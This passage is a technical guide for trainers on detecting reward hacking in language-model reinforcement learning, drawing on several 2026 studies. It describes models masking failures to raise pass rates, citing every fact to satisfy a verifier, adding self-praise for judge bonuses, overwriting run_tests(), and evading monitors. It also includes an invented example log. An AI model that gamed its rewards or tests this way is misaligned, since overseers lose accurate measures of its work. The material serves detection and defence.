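The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one run of the larger model takes about 49, so the simulator appears to save computation when a trainer wants to compare three or more options. But Deng and colleagues also sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems to measure the starting rates. That is about a million answers, roughly the number generated in 20 of their training runs, and they don't report how much computation this took. The simulator also requires a detector for the hack and example runs in the same environment, so it can help a trainer schedule training around a known loophole but can't find a new one.

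### What to log during the run

The training reward is the number most exposed to gaming, so the trainer needs others to compare it with.

| What to log | Warning pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate among attempts that count, and among all attempts | The first rises while the second stays level or falls | Training is moving failures out of the count |
| Share of attempts masked or screened, by cause and task difficulty | It rises mainly on tasks the policy seldom solves | The policy is avoiding negative rewards, as Composer did |
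| The same share, for a monitor | It falls, but the held-out score doesn't improve | The policy may be evading the monitor |
| Effective batch size (attempts with a non-zero advantage) | It shrinks steadily | Training is stagnating, and each missed hack has more weight |
| Monitor's recall and false positive rate on newly labelled attempts | Recall falls, but not on stored examples | The policy now favours hacks that the monitor misses |
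| Score on held-out tasks without the gate | It stays level or falls while training reward rises | The policy is improving only at getting reward |

An unfinished attempt counts as a failure in the pass rate for all attempts. An attempt that a monitor screened out may have passed its tests, so the trainer has to check it by hand or with stricter tests.

A monitor's accuracy can fall during training, so the trainer needs fresh labels, including some for attempts the monitor did not flag. Suppose a monitor flags 40 of 256 attempts, and 30 of those are hacks. The trainer also labels 54 of the 216 unflagged attempts and finds five more hacks, which suggests about 20 among all 216. The monitor's recall is then about 30/50, or 60%. Labelling only the flagged attempts would have shown that 75% of the flags were correct, but not how many hacks the monitor missed.

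The next table is an invented log from a run that masks unfinished attempts, with 256 attempts per step.

| Step | Masked | Counted | Correct | Pass rate, counted attempts | Pass rate, all attempts | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 230 | 92 | 40% | 36% | 35% |
| 100 | 77 | 179 | 82 | 46% | 32% | 31% |
| 200 | 128 | 128 | 70 | 55% | 27% | 27% |

The policy gives 22 fewer correct answers at step 200 than at the start, but a trainer who watched only the pass rate for counted attempts would see an improvement of 15 points. Wrong answers have also fallen by 80, from 138 to 58, and the 102 extra masked attempts account for both drops. Accuracy on finished attempts diverged from overall accuracy in the same way in one of Skywork-OR1's runs.

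Before changing the mask, the trainer can let some of the masked attempts run past the limit to see whether they were promising or hopeless. The model at step 0 has the best held-out score of the three models, so training should restart from there.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run in which a reward diverged from the quality it was meant to measure. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained to explain why an access rule had allowed or blocked a request. A program can compute exactly which facts determined each decision, so the explanations can be scored exactly. One reward checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so an explanation that cited every fact would always pass. After 150 steps this reward stood at 0.94, but the exact score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead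 raised that score to 0.87.

The hack was visible in the number of cited facts, which rose to 7.5 in one run and 8.6 in another, but the word count was not unusual. In one late explanation, the model cited eight facts where three were enough. A trainer should therefore log the specific behaviours that the audit found the gate misses, as well as general measures such as length.

Arunkumar and colleagues audited their checks before training by presenting pairs of explanations and counting how often each check ranked the worse one higher. The check for sufficient facts did so 21% of the time. Another check, which tested only whether the model named the right decision, did no better than chance. Training on that check stalled because almost every attempt earned the full reward, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. In ten repeat runs with other models and settings, training on the check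 for sufficient facts always gave a lower exact score than training on the exact score itself. The gap varied widely, so the audit predicted the kind of failure better than its severity.

### Finding the onset in a log

When a language model judges open-ended writing, there is usually no exact score to compare with. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed in June 2026 that supplies one. The reward is

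ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The ordinary judge's score remains available throughout as a cleaner measure of quality.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, with one feature at a time. Hacking emerged in six of the eight combinations of task and feature, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start earlier when answers with the feature were more likely to be good at the beginning of training. The rank correlation over the six runs, calculated here from the published figures, is −0.83. A plausible explanation is that ordinary learning reinforces the feature along with the good answers, until the feature is common enough for the bonus to become the main reinforcement.

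A held-out test may miss a hack if its grader has the same weakness as the training reward. In the testbed, a model trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 23.7% on a strict test of instruction following, compared with 33.3% for one trained without it. On Arena-Hard, a general test that a language model grades, the first model scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5.

Wang and colleagues then built an agent that reads training logs and looks for the start of hacking. It sees the prompts, the answers, the grading criteria and the total reward, but not the ordinary judge's score. It can read any step, search for patterns and run its own calculations. On the six runs, its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and it cost about five cents per run. A general coding agent using the same language model was off by 33 steps. A simpler monitor that judged samples from each step separately missed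 the hacking in three of the six runs. Since all six runs contained hacking, the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a run without it.

In its successful searches, the agent compared early and late answers, picked a suspicious feature, measured how common it was at widely spaced steps, and then looked closely at where it rose. A person can do the same with seven checks in a 600-step run, one every 100 steps from the start. If the rise is sudden, halving the interval five times then locates it to within about three steps. Comparing only the first and last steps doesn't work; a trial version of the agent did this and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

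Some warning signs may appear before the hacks. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tests saved versions of a model on a stored set of hacks, looking for signs that the model has learned what the flawed reward favours. These signs rose about 40 steps before the hacking rate did, and they helped predict hacking even in versions that still rarely hacked.

### When a test finds no hacking

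*Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, to produce reward hacking using about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of deliberate loophole, each accompanied by a hint. The researchers tried many forms of reinforcement learning, mostly on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

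These models may still be unsafe to train with loopholes, since the smaller Qwen3-4B readily learned to overwrite run_tests(). One trick worked on every problem in that experiment, whereas EleutherAI used 26 kinds of loophole, and its researchers suspect that Qwen3 models don't readily carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another. Fine-tuning on examples of hacking supported this. Afterwards, Qwen3-32B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35% of new kinds of exploit when asked to look. Without being asked, GPT-OSS-20B still used about 25%, but Qwen3-32B used fewer than 5%. A negative test therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt, loopholes and training length that it covered.

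EleutherAI has also tried to estimate the rate of hacks that are too rare to appear in a sample. The method starts the model's reasoning with an opening that leads towards a hack, then corrects for how unlikely the model was to write that opening itself. If a model hacks 10% of the time after an opening it would write once in a million answers, hacks that follow that opening add one per ten million answers to the estimate. Early in training the estimates were far too low, at about 3 in a billion when the true rate was about 3 in 10,000. Most early hacks followed ordinary reasoning that didn't mention cheating, so the method missed them. A monitor that searches the reasoning for stated intentions to cheat would miss them too.

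The trend in these estimates was more useful. It perfectly separated the kinds of exploit that later became common from those that didn't. But this was an easy test, because most negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits. The training also used imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

Chance can also make a risky gate look safe. Wong and colleagues judge a gate by the share of runs that fail, meaning that hacks outnumber correct answers or accuracy drops below half its starting level. If 40% of runs fail, as they did under perfect screening, a trainer who tries one run has a 60% chance of seeing no failures, and one who tries three has a 22% chance. If no run fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is 63% after three runs, 26% after ten and 10% after thirty.
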